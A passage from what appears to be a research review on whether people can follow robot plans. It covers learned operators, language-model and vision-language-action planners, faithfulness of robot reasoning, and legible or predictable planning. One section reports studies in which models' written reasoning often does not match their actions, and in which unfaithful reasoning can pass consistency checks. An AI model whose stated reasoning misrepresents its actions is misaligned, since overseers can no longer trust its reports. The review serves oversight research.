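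These classifiers label the starting state, and IVNTR's planner also uses them to check, while it works out the physical details, whether each proposed action has had its intended result. The robot depends heavily on these judgements, which nobody can interpret. When Li and colleagues switched off the checks, success on new tasks fell from 93.2% to 16.8% in one environment and from 88.4% to 1.4% in another.

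Small errors accumulate here too when a condition covers many objects. Suppose the robot may wipe a table only if no toy is on it, and its classifier is right about each toy 98% of the time, independently. If there are twenty toys and none is on the table, the classifier is right about all of them only 67% of the time. Otherwise, the robot wrongly refuses to wipe the table. Li and colleagues warn that neural predicates become less reliable in conditions that cover every object.

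Such conditions also make it harder to trace a step. In UniPred's table-clearing task, wiping requires that P_toy_table_0 is false for every toy. The planner computes this combined condition from the individual toys after each step, and no operator lists it as an effect. A program that traces causal links by looking for the step that made the condition true would find only the removal of the last toy, although wiping depends on the earlier removals too. The program would have to break the condition down into one fact per toy to find those earlier removals.

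### Effects left out on purpose

*Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict* (Kumar, McClinton and colleagues, 2022) describes learned operators that omit some effects by design, whereas a hand-written operator may omit an effect because its author forgot it. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a robot collects books from around a living room and puts them on a shelf. When it moves towards a particular book, it may end up within reach of five objects, and which five depends on how the room is arranged. An operator that listed them all would describe only that situation.

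Their program therefore keeps only the changes that matter later in the demonstration. It finds these by working backwards from the goal:

- After the last step, the necessary facts are the goal conditions.
- Before any step, they are that step's preconditions, plus whatever was necessary after the step and the step didn't itself make true.

Causal links carry these facts, so an overseer can still trace how one step supports another. But she can't assume that a fact is false because the plan doesn't mention it. The learned operator for moving to a book makes that book reachable and treats every other object as out of reach, because any of them might be. As a result, the robot may reposition itself beside a second book that it could already reach, which would look pointless to someone watching.

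What counts as necessary also depends on the training tasks. Suppose a robot puts a mug in the fridge in front of the milk. If no goal or later step in the demonstrations involved getting the milk out, the learned operator won't include "the milk is blocked" among its effects. The plan would be correct and complete for the robot's task, but it would omit an effect that matters to the next person who wants the milk.

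Leaving effects out greatly helps the robot. Kumar and colleagues report 69% success on new book-sorting tasks and 77% on collecting cans around a house, while no other method they tested exceeded 1% on either. In the ordinary painting environment, where actions have few side effects, a method that models every observed change did just as well as theirs. When they let the robot be next to many objects at once, that method fell from 99.0% to zero, while theirs stayed at 99.2%.

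### Operators that change as the robot learns

When operators are learned from data, adding or deleting one can change the others. Kumar and colleagues' program starts with no operators and adds one whenever it finds a demonstrated transition that the existing ones don't explain. The new operator may explain some transitions better than an old one did, so the program regroups the transitions and recalculates every operator's preconditions and negative effects. It does the same when it deletes an operator to simplify the model.

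In their experiments, this all happened before the robot attempted new tasks. If a robot kept learning in someone's home, however, learning one thing could change an operator that an overseer had already checked for another. In the kitchen example, a single demonstration with a dirty cup would remove "clean" from the preconditions of "put in". The robot would then stop washing dirty mugs before putting them in the fridge, although neither the goal nor the kitchen had changed. Comparing the old and new plans would reveal the missing step, unless the mug was already clean. In that case the plans would be identical, and the overseer could find the difference only by comparing the operators.

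Changing the planner's search software can also change the vocabulary, even if the robot's world stays the same. When Silver and colleagues gave their planner a different search heuristic for stacking blocks, the program learned a new predicate, "not on any block". This predicate suited the new heuristic very well, and the planner explored less than a thirtieth as many states as it did with the hand-written predicates. So if engineers replace the search software and rerun the learning, an overseer may have to learn a different set of concepts for the same robot and blocks.

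### What an overseer can still read

A plan made from learned operators can still be easy to read as a list. In the predicate-invention work of 2022 and 2025, people supply and name the controllers, so a plan for the painting task might read "pick, wash, dry, paint, place". The preconditions and effects contain the unnamed symbols, which affects traceability more than predictability. An overseer can see that washing comes before painting, but the reason is written in terms such as P4. With neuro-symbolic skills, the program discovers the skills, so it is the skills that have no names, while people supply the predicates that describe what they do.

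The list is also only as reliable as the operators used to produce it. In three of Silver and colleagues' four environments, the robot could carry out the first plan it found at least 98% of the time. In the tools environment, where their formulas couldn't express some physical constraints, it could do so 42.8% of the time.

Learned models can be more readable when people supply the vocabulary. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, learn if-then rules instead of searching for a plan. Their system, BISON, works backwards through each demonstration to find the conditions that made each action useful, then replaces the particular objects with slots. For moving objects between places, it needs only four rules, tried in order:

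1. If the robot is holding an object at its destination, put it down.
2. If it is holding an object somewhere else, go to the destination.
3. If its hand is free and it is beside an object that belongs elsewhere, pick the object up.
4. If its hand is free and such an object is in another place, go there.

Someone who knows these rules can predict most of a very long task, just as someone who knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi can predict the moves. But if ten objects are out of place, the rules don't determine which one the robot fetches first.

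Chen and colleagues tested BISON in eight simulated environments, where it solved longer tasks with more objects than neural networks that control the robot directly could. When physical movement was ignored, its rules could solve problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute. A neural network still carries out each action, and someone has to provide the predicates and a way to recognise them in the robot's observations.

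Pre-trained language and vision models could name the predicates. The language model in UniPred proposes predicates from its general knowledge and could label them at the same time. In practice, the predicates still have labels such as P_toy_table_0, from which a reader can tell that the predicate relates a toy to a table but not how. A better name would help, but it would describe what the language model proposed, whereas the classifier learns from the demonstrations. If every toy on the table in the demonstrations was also near the camera, a predicate named "on the table" might detect nearness to the camera instead. An overseer would need to test the name on scenes where a toy is on the table or near the camera, but not both.

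Another option is for the skill to predict its own effects. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* presents PACTS, a system whose learned skills produce a movement and a prediction of its symbolic effects at the same time. A planner can use the predictions to combine skills, monitor progress and replan after a failure. An overseer can more easily check a skill that outputs "the drawer will be open" than one that only moves the arm. But someone still has to check that the drawer is open, because one model generates both the movement and the prediction, and the same mistake could affect both.

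It is unclear how well people understand these operators. Silver, Kumar, Li and their colleagues measured how many tasks their robots solved and how quickly they planned. None of the experiments described here asked people to read a learned operator and say what it meant or what the robot would do next. The examples of P4 and P1_1 suggest that people would struggle, but they don't show how often people would make mistakes or how much a good name would help. A direct test would show people a learned operator and several photographs, and ask in which scenes the robot could take the action.

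## Are robots driven by language models or end-to-end policies easier to follow?

Many recent robots don't plan with operators. In some, a language model writes the plan in ordinary words. Others do the whole task without stating a plan, using a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A plan in words is easier to read than a precondition such as P4, but it helps an overseer only if the plan is sound and the robot follows it.

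### What an overseer can see

| Design | What she can read before the robot moves | What she can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with operators | Every step, with its preconditions and effects | Why the planner chose this plan over others |
| Language model choosing from a library of skills | A list of steps | Whether each step will be possible when the robot reaches it |
| Two-level system, in which one model writes subtasks for a VLA | A list of subtasks, which may change as the robot works | How the VLA turns a subtask into movements |
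| Single VLA | The instruction | Any steps between the instruction and the movements |

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that plans with operators. The system takes one pair of images, and a vision-language model names the objects and turns the instruction into a symbolic goal, such as a packet of crackers on each tray. A task and motion planner then works out the actions, grasps and positions, adding steps if something is in the way, such as a drinks can that blocks every grasp on a packet. The system calculates the arm's whole path before the arm moves, so an overseer could inspect everything in advance. But it doesn't look at the scene again, so it can't retry if an object slips.

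In *Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a language model that chooses from four skills (open, grasp, place and close). For each step, it also marks a box or point on the camera image to specify where the robot acts. On ten tasks with a real robot arm, it succeeded 10% of the time at first and 70% after extra training on plans extracted from robot videos. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a newer commercial model from Google for understanding video, coordinating tools and getting several robots to work together.

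The boxes and points matter because words can be vague. In an example from Microsoft's *GroundedPlanBench*, a robot has to put four napkins on a couch. A small language model called each one "napkin on the table", and a second model that located objects picked the same napkin every time. When GPT-5.2 wrote the plan instead, it used phrases such as "top-left napkin", but the second model still picked the same one. An overseer reading either plan would probably have thought it was fine.

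*Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level system called LoHo-Manip. Its upper model, the manager, takes the current image, lists which subtasks are done and which remain, and draws a line on the image to show where the gripper should go. A VLA then moves the arm for a short time, and the manager updates the list and the line. For example, if the robot picks up a piece of toy sushi instead of the corn, the manager adds "drop the sushi" to the list.

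An overseer of LoHo-Manip always has a current list of subtasks, but it may differ from the one she approved, and it may not control the arm. Liu and colleagues trained the VLA to follow the line and made the subtask text optional, so the line is probably a better guide to the next movement than the text.

A robot with a readable list can still fail to finish the job. In *GT-VLA* (2026), a reproduction of LoHo-Manip completed 22.3% of unfamiliar tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 43.8% for GT-VLA's own system. No official LoHo-Manip code was available, so the original might do better.

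Shen and colleagues describe a single VLA, π0.5-DROID, which is a version of a Physical Intelligence model that learned from 350 hours of demonstrations. It runs at 15 steps per second and produces 15 actions at a time, each a set of joint speeds and a gripper command, so its output covers about one second of movement. If it controlled the mug robot, an overseer would have the instruction and the next second of joint speeds, but no intermediate step showing that the robot was going to open the fridge first.

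Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets developers adapt the company's latest VLAs to their own robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

### Do operators make a robot easier or harder to understand?

Some researchers argue that explicit operators and separate modules let people inspect a robot's behaviour. Shen and colleagues ran 173 trials of TiPToP and traced each of the 55 failures to a particular part of the system. Bad grasps caused 31, wrong estimates of objects' shapes caused 13, and misidentified objects caused 6. In the other 5, the planner didn't find a workable plan in time. They point out that this kind of diagnosis is difficult with a single network.

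This is good evidence that an engineer can find out what went wrong in a system like TiPToP, but it doesn't show that a person could predict what the robot would do. Most of the diagnoses also concern the modules around the planner, such as the one that proposes grasps, so they provide little evidence about whether the operators themselves are easy to follow.

The opposing argument is that combining many operators makes a robot opaque, even if each one is clear. The growth of the plan space and of chains of causal links supports this. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that people mostly can't observe how a software agent built on a language model breaks down a goal or sets priorities, and that a small early error can spread to dependent tasks. But these agents don't plan with operators, so some of their opacity comes from the language model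 itself. When a robot does plan with operators, a program can at least recover which steps depend on which.

Operators can be both inspectable and opaque, because the two claims make different comparisons. The claim that operators are inspectable compares them with neural networks, mainly on single steps and single faults. For example, "open the fridge" has stated preconditions and effects, which a second of joint speeds lacks. The claim that operators become opaque is about whole plans, and compares a long chain of operators with a short one.

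Replacing the operators with a single VLA wouldn't remove the difficulty of a long task. A one-armed robot would still have to open the fridge before picking up the mug, and the overseer would no longer have a written record of why. A planner that uses operators may, however, find unusual ways to satisfy such dependencies.

A VLA learns from human demonstrations, so it may do things in a familiar order that is easier to predict, whereas a planner may choose any order that works. But Shen and colleagues observed that π0.5-DROID often hovered over objects and repeatedly tried to grasp them, which would be hard to anticipate. They didn't test whether people could predict either system.

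A readable plan doesn't necessarily make a robot less capable. In 165 trials, some run by an outside team and some by TiPToP's designers, TiPToP succeeded 98 times and the VLA π0.5-DROID 55 times. The VLA did slightly better on simple tasks (27 of 40, compared with 22 of 40), but TiPToP did much better on multi-step tasks (23 of 40, compared with 6 of 40). With the right training, a VLA can still do better overall. On MolmoSpaces, a large simulated benchmark, TiPToP succeeded 46.1% of the time, while a VLA trained on data from the same family of simulators succeeded 60.1% of the time.

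### Do robots do what they write?

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences of reasoning before they act, which might give an overseer the explanation that a single network otherwise lacks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. Suppose a self-driving car writes that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If that reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree isn't there.

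One way to test faithfulness is to change the text and see whether the movements change to match. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes new reasoning before every ten actions. They replaced its reasoning in 100 simulated episodes:

| Reasoning supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
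| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| The model's own, with actions reversed (such as "release" for "grasp") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though 100 episodes are too few to rule out an effect of up to about ten percentage points. The text did affect the movements, but its meaning didn't seem to determine how they changed. Replacing the text with gibberish changed the gripper command in 22.2% of the edited blocks of ten actions, and reversing the actions in the text changed it in 18.8%.

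Karnik and colleagues also compared what DeepThinkVLA wrote with what its gripper did in 1,509 episodes. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way during the next ten actions only 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and barely moved in the other 76.1%. Some of these cases may be harmless, because the model may write "grasp" while the robot is still approaching an object, well before the gripper closes, but this doesn't explain the movements in the opposite direction. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

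The text can also be wrong about the scene. In one case, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding a moka pot when its gripper was empty. Karnik and colleagues built a program that steers the model towards correct reasoning as it writes. As rated by an AI judge, the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. An overseer would have had a more accurate account of the scene, but the robot's success rate hardly changed (78.9% before and 78.3% after).

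Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that the words matter more when the robot can learn its goal only from language. They tested the same model on ten tasks set in one simulated scene, so the picture alone doesn't show which task to do. They swapped the names of objects, such as changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and ran 600 episodes in each condition.

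Success fell by 20.8 percentage points when the instruction was right but the reasoning named the wrong objects, and by 85.8 points when the instruction was wrong and the model generated its reasoning from that instruction. Supplying the correct reasoning alongside the wrong instruction recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points, and success improved on all ten tasks.

These results are consistent with the gibberish test. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its reasoning to identify objects when the picture doesn't make the goal clear, and otherwise relies mostly on the picture. Karnik and colleagues note that Trinh's group also found the model insensitive to the order of the steps in its reasoning. An overseer should therefore treat object names such as "the stove" as better evidence of what the robot will do than words for order or actions, such as "first", "then" or "release".

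Other models follow their reasoning more closely. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave the model GraspVLA an instruction along with reasoning that described a different task. The model did the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never did the task in the instruction. They also cite work by Zawalski and colleagues, in which rewriting a robot's reasoning based on human feedback raised its success rate on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

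Karnik and colleagues found a similar effect in Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA for driving. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model wrote that it should continue because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers substituted reasoning about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. Across 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the model towards correct reasoning reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%.

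Better driving doesn't always come with better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo driving model, one with extra training to make its path closer to an expert driver's. An annotator judged the reasoning in 200 samples. The extra training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. If developers train a robot only on its movements, its explanations may not improve with its performance.

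Foutter and colleagues propose checking whether each part of the reasoning fits with the others. They divide it into a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, then compare five pairs:

- the scene and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the movement
- the justification and the movement

Each R is 1 if its pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Overall consistency is the product of the five values, F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅, so a single mismatch makes it zero. A driving model rewarded for consistency responded to rare, artificially altered scenes 1.6 times as well as an existing model did.

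They also prove that faithful reasoning must pass these checks, but that unfaithful reasoning can pass them too. Suppose the mug robot writes "the fridge is shut, so I will open it" and then opens it. All five pairs could be consistent even if the robot reaches for the handle only because every demonstration began that way. To find out, someone would have to leave the fridge open and see whether the robot still reached for the handle.

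Another approach is to make the robot follow its written plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a written plan and the physical result of the robot's movements. To reduce the gap, its system considers several possible movements and chooses ones that fit the plan. This should make the plan a better guide to what happens next, but it doesn't improve the plan itself.

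### Are long plans in words correct?

Language models make more mistakes as plans get longer. In *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025), models plan in a simple grid of rooms with doors, keys and other objects. The prompt gives every position and rule in text, so the models don't have to interpret images or guess what an action does. In one test, they had to break a mission into subgoals such as "go next to the door", "open" and "pick up", which are similar in size to the ground actions of the mug errand. The table shows how often the first plan worked exactly as written:

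| Subgoals needed | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 94.9% | 77.6% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| 3–4 | 70.9% | 59.3% | 57.8% | 41.6% |
| 5–6 | 58.9% | 18.9% | 21.1% | 6.7% |
| 7–9 | 36.6% | 14.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These four models' plans usually had the right goal, and mostly failed because they left out steps needed to reach it. For example, GPT-5.4 included opening the red door that the mission mentioned but not the other doors on the route. When a solver program could add missing subgoals, 56% to 72% of the models' longest plans succeeded.

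An overseer could easily miss such an omission, since people leave out the same steps when they give directions. If the robot adds the missing steps itself, it will do things that weren't in the plan she approved. However, the test is strict and also fails plans that leave out a final "drop" step that the solver program expects. Only 19 missions needed ten or more subgoals.

In another test, the models had to list every turn and forward step needed to reach an object. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a valid route 99.7% of the time when the solver's route had at most 10 actions, and 22.2% of the time when it had more than 30. Kimi K2.5's rate fell from 88.2% to 36.4%. A basic search program can solve all of these problems.

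The models were much better at working out where a given list of actions would lead. With 26 or more actions, Kimi K2.5 was right 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 77%. So their difficulty with long routes probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the rules.

The two Claude models wrote out their reasoning, and Malek and colleagues found that both models used a simple method. They proposed an L-shaped route, checked it for obstacles, and shifted it by a row or column if one was in the way. A person could probably predict these routes more easily than those of a search program. But the method fails when the only way through has more turns, which is more likely over longer distances.

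Accuracy declines similarly as plans for real scenes get longer. Jung and colleagues tested models on 1,009 tasks based on photographs of robot workspaces. A plan counted as correct only if every action was right and in the right place. With detailed instructions, Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tested, correctly planned 67.2% of tasks that needed one to four actions, 52.0% of those that needed five to eight, and 42.7% of those that needed nine or more. With general instructions such as "tidy up the table", the figures were 57.1%, 31.7% and 17.9%.

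With detailed instructions, about 73% of the model's individual actions were correct in short plans and 75% in long ones, so long plans failed more often mainly because they had more places to go wrong. Jung and colleagues score a grasp and the placement that follows it as one unit, so a plan with nine or more actions has at least five units. If mistakes were independent, at most about 24% of those plans would be entirely correct (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). In fact, 42.7% were, which suggests that mistakes cluster in certain tasks. Finding a few steps of a long plan correct therefore gives an overseer some reason to trust the rest, but not enough to leave it unchecked.

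These language models are all older than GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the strongest system on *LADDER*. Malek and colleagues also left extended reasoning at its default setting. Current models can probably plan further ahead, so the exact lengths at which the older ones fail matter less than the pattern of failures.

PDDL tasks provide another test, because a program can check the answer against formal rules. Malek and colleagues cite results from PlanBench, a collection based on planning competitions, in which even models designed for reasoning did much worse on long tasks. Replacing the operators' names with meaningless words makes such tests more revealing. A classical planner can still solve the tasks, because it uses only the preconditions and effects. A language model that does worse after the change was probably relying on the usual meanings of the original names.

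Relying on the usual meanings of words would be a problem for a robot whose body differs from a person's. A language model trained on many descriptions of people putting things in fridges might write "pick up the mug, open the fridge, put the mug in". This plan is shorter and more natural than the seven-step plan, and an overseer would find it easy to predict, but a robot with one arm couldn't carry it out.

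## Can a robot choose plans that people can anticipate?

A planner often has many valid plans to choose from, and it usually picks one that uses little time or energy, or the first one its search finds. Researchers have built planners that also consider how easily a person could follow each plan, though the plans they choose are usually somewhat longer. Some of these planners aim for legibility, others for predictability or explicability, and the best plan by one of these measures may be poor by another.

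### Legible, predictable and explicable plans

Suppose a robot has to make a mug of tea and put the milk beside it. It must boil the water, put a tea bag in the mug, pour the water and take the milk out of the fridge. Pouring has to come after boiling the water and adding the tea bag, but the robot can take out the milk at any time. The four steps therefore have eight possible orders, all equally long.

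| First step | Reason to choose it | Orders left for the other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Boil the water | Explicable: most people would start this way | 3 |
| Put the tea bag in the mug | Legible: an observer can tell at once that the robot is making tea, not coffee | 3 |
| Take out the milk | Predictable: an observer who knows the robot is making tea has the fewest orders to choose between | 2 |

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a score for each property. A plan is less explicable the further it is from the nearest plan the observer expects, and more legible the fewer candidate goals it leaves open. The predictability of an opening is inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer thinks the robot could finish, so taking out the milk scores 1/2 and the other two openings score 1/3.

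A plan can be explicable without being predictable, because the observer may expect several plans equally. The reverse can also happen. In one example, a robot with an arm that sticks out takes a roundabout route to avoid hitting a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the route strange, but can predict the rest of it after the first move.

The right measure depends on who is watching. An overseer who gave the robot its goal gains little from legibility, but a visitor who walks into the kitchen may need it most.

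### From arm movements to plans

The distinction between legibility and predictability comes from research on robot arms. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two are fundamentally different and often conflict, although earlier work had often treated legibility as a result of predictable movement. Suppose an arm reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side. Someone who knows the target expects the arm to move in a straight line, but that path doesn't show other observers which object it is heading for until late in the movement. A curve that swings away from the other object shows the target sooner, but it is longer and less expected.

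*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a standard formula for legibility:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | movement up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal at time t, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. Suppose there are three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the observer assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 during a straight reach, the reach has a legibility of 0.57. A curved reach with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 has a legibility of 0.87.

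Exaggerating a movement too much makes the robot's intent less clear. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a movement could depart from what people expect. Legible movements within this limit significantly helped novice users identify the goal, but movements beyond it were confusing and left users significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

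Newer studies still mostly concern single movements. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control a movement together, and the robot moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred. This reduced users' effort by 27% but lengthened the average task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), sudden replanning or jittery movement can surprise people even when the goal is clear.

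A planner for arm movements can reasonably assume that people expect something close to a straight line, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that no such simple assumption works for task plans. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot can't easily move around, breaking the bulbs might take the least effort, but nobody would expect it.

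### Learning what people expect of a plan

Zhang and colleagues look for the plan with the lowest value of:

cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the person expects

The weight α sets how much extra cost is acceptable for a plan closer to expectations. Suppose the mug robot's visitor thinks it has two hands. She expects it to go to the table, pick up the mug, go to the fridge, open it, put the mug in and close the door. One measure of distance that Sreedharan and colleagues describe is the share of actions that the two plans don't have in common:

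distance = 1 − (number of different actions in both plans ÷ number of different actions in either plan)

The robot's usual seven-step plan and hers share five of their eight distinct actions, so the distance is 0.375. If the robot can also put the mug down beside the fridge while it opens the door, it has an eight-step plan that includes all six of her actions, which reduces the distance to 0.25. If every action costs 1, the planner chooses the eight-step plan when α is greater than 8.

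This calculation requires the robot to know what the person expects, which it usually doesn't. Zhang and colleagues estimate this from labelled examples:

1. People watch a plan one action at a time. They label each action with the task it seems to serve and the task they expect next. If they can't see what an action is for, they leave its label empty.
2. A conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, learns to predict these labels from each action and the state of the world after it.
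3. The planner predicts the labels for possible plans during its search and favours plans with better scores.

In one example, a rover has to put a resource in a storage area and observe two locations. It first drives to a resource and loads it, as a person would expect. The person then expects it to go to the storage area, but it drives the other way. She can still explain this as a trip to observe something, so she labels the action "observe". When the rover turns back, she can't explain the move and leaves its label empty.

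The explicability score is the share of actions with a label. The predictability score is the share of points in the plan at which the person correctly names the next task. Naming the next task is easier than naming the next action, and much easier than naming every remaining action, so the score may suit an overseer who thinks of a long plan as a few large tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks that looked the same. Heavy blocks took the robot more effort to lift, so the plan that took the least effort sometimes included extra steps to avoid lifting one. Thirteen people watched videos of eight tasks. They could see the purpose of 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% of those in the explicable plans. Their average ratings out of 10 were 6.92 for the least-effort plans and 9.65 for the explicable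 plans.

These are large differences, but the researchers chose tasks where the most efficient plan was likely to look strange. The only label available was "building tower", so the test doesn't show whether people could predict the next step. Someone who knew which blocks were heavy might have found the most efficient plans sensible.

Zhang and colleagues also tested longer plans in simulation, with a program in place of human labellers. In six trials, an ordinary planner's plans averaged about 22 to 24 steps. Plans chosen for predictability averaged 23 to 26 steps and scored significantly better on both measures. They put the extra length at about 10%, although their listed averages give 6.5%. Either increase is small, but the program labelled actions by simple rules, such as whether they brought the rover closer to its goal, and people may be harder to satisfy.

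### Openings that make the rest clear

A person who watches a robot gets information from its first few actions, and a planner can choose them with this in mind. Fisac and colleagues call a plan t-predictable if someone who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer all the others. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_T, they define t-predictability as:

Pₜ = P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | start, goal, a₁, …, aₜ)

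By the rules of conditional probability, this equals the probability of the whole plan divided by the total probability of all plans that begin with the same t actions. With the noisily rational observer described earlier, the cost of the opening cancels out:

Pₜ = exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible ways to finish

A t-predictable planner chooses the whole plan, including the opening, that makes Pₜ as high as possible. When t is 0, this is ordinary predictability, and the planner chooses the lowest-cost plan. When t is 1 or more, the cost of the opening no longer counts, so the planner will choose a strange first move if it makes the rest easier to predict.

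Fisac and colleagues use a map where the shortest route leaves the order of three targets unclear. On this map, a 1-predictable robot starts at target 1 instead of target 5, so people can be fairly sure it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

A smaller example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a robot has to visit three rooms along a corridor. Room A is 2 metres to its left. Rooms B and C face each other 3 metres to its right and are 1 metre apart. With β = 1 and cost measured in metres, the model gives:

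| Route | Length | Chance of predicting it before the robot moves | Chance of predicting the rest after the first room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 m | 36% | 50% |
| B, C, A | 9 m | 13% | 98% |

If the robot visits room A first, it could just as well go to B or C next, but if it visits B first, going anywhere but C next would be wasteful. Visiting B first adds one metre to the route and nearly doubles the chance that someone watching will predict the rest correctly. However, it makes an overseer who has to predict the route before it starts much less likely to get it right. A robot that needs approval in advance and also works beside people may therefore have to give up some of one kind of predictability to gain more of the other.

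Fisac and colleagues' online experiment also compared three planners, which optimised for an observer who had seen zero, one or two targets. Participants generally predicted best when the planner's assumption matched the number of targets they had seen. After two targets, however, the two-target planner's advantage over the one-target planner was not statistically significant. The researchers chose maps on which these planners should help most, so the gains would probably be smaller on typical maps.

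The 2-predictable robot's opening moves confused and frustrated many participants. Some who had seen both opening moves found the rest easy to predict, while others complained of "weird starting points". People who had seen fewer than two moves reacted worse. One wrote that the robot "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising for a mixture of values of t, so that a plan never looks too strange, but they did not test this.

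They then tested the 1-predictable planner in person with 14 participants. An autonomous robot visited five targets, and each participant steered a small toy robot to clear the third, fourth and fifth targets before the autonomous robot arrived. To do this, participants had to work out the order of its visits early enough to act on it. They completed significantly more trials with the 1-predictable robot than with a robot that took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

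This is better evidence than a rating of how clear a plan seems, because participants had to use their predictions. However, the task was as small as the online ones. Fisac and colleagues expect that in realistic uses people will have only a few actions left to predict, because people struggle to reason about long sequences. Their method may therefore work better for the next few steps of a long plan than for the whole plan.

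### Legible plans from standard planners

Legible planning needs a list of the goals an observer might consider and a way to estimate which one the observer would infer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) does this with existing planning software for PDDL tasks. Its newest reference is from 2020, so the work may have been done several years before it was posted.

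Their program first asks a planner for up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. For each plan, it looks at the first step, then the first two steps, and so on. At each point, it estimates how well the steps so far fit each candidate goal:

R = cost of the cheapest plan for that goal ÷ cost of the cheapest plan for that goal that includes the steps so far

Suppose the mug robot is standing at the sink and might be about to put the mug in the fridge or bring it back to the sink. It starts by going to the fridge. This is part of the shortest plan for putting the mug in the fridge, so R = 7/7 = 1 for that goal. Bringing the mug to the sink normally takes four steps but takes five with this detour, so R = 4/5 = 0.8. The program converts these values into probabilities, which favour the fridge. It then scores each plan by averaging its legibility over all its steps and subtracting a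 penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest score.

The program can calculate R with the observer's model of the task instead of the robot's. In a rescue example, a commander's map doesn't show the obstacles that a scout robot has detected. The robot chooses a route that looks clear on the commander's map, even though the robot has to cross some obstacles along the way.

Persiani and Hellström tested nine kinds of task, with ten problems of each kind and four candidate goals for each problem. The table shows legibility and length as multiples of the values for the shortest plan, when the simulated observer sees every action:

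| Task | Average shortest plan (steps) | Legibility, no length penalty | Length, no length penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 31.3 | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Ferry | 28.3 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 24.9 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 17.2 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 17.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
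| Satellite | 16.6 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Blocks world | 15.3 | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen | 10.6 | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Campus | 4.9 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |

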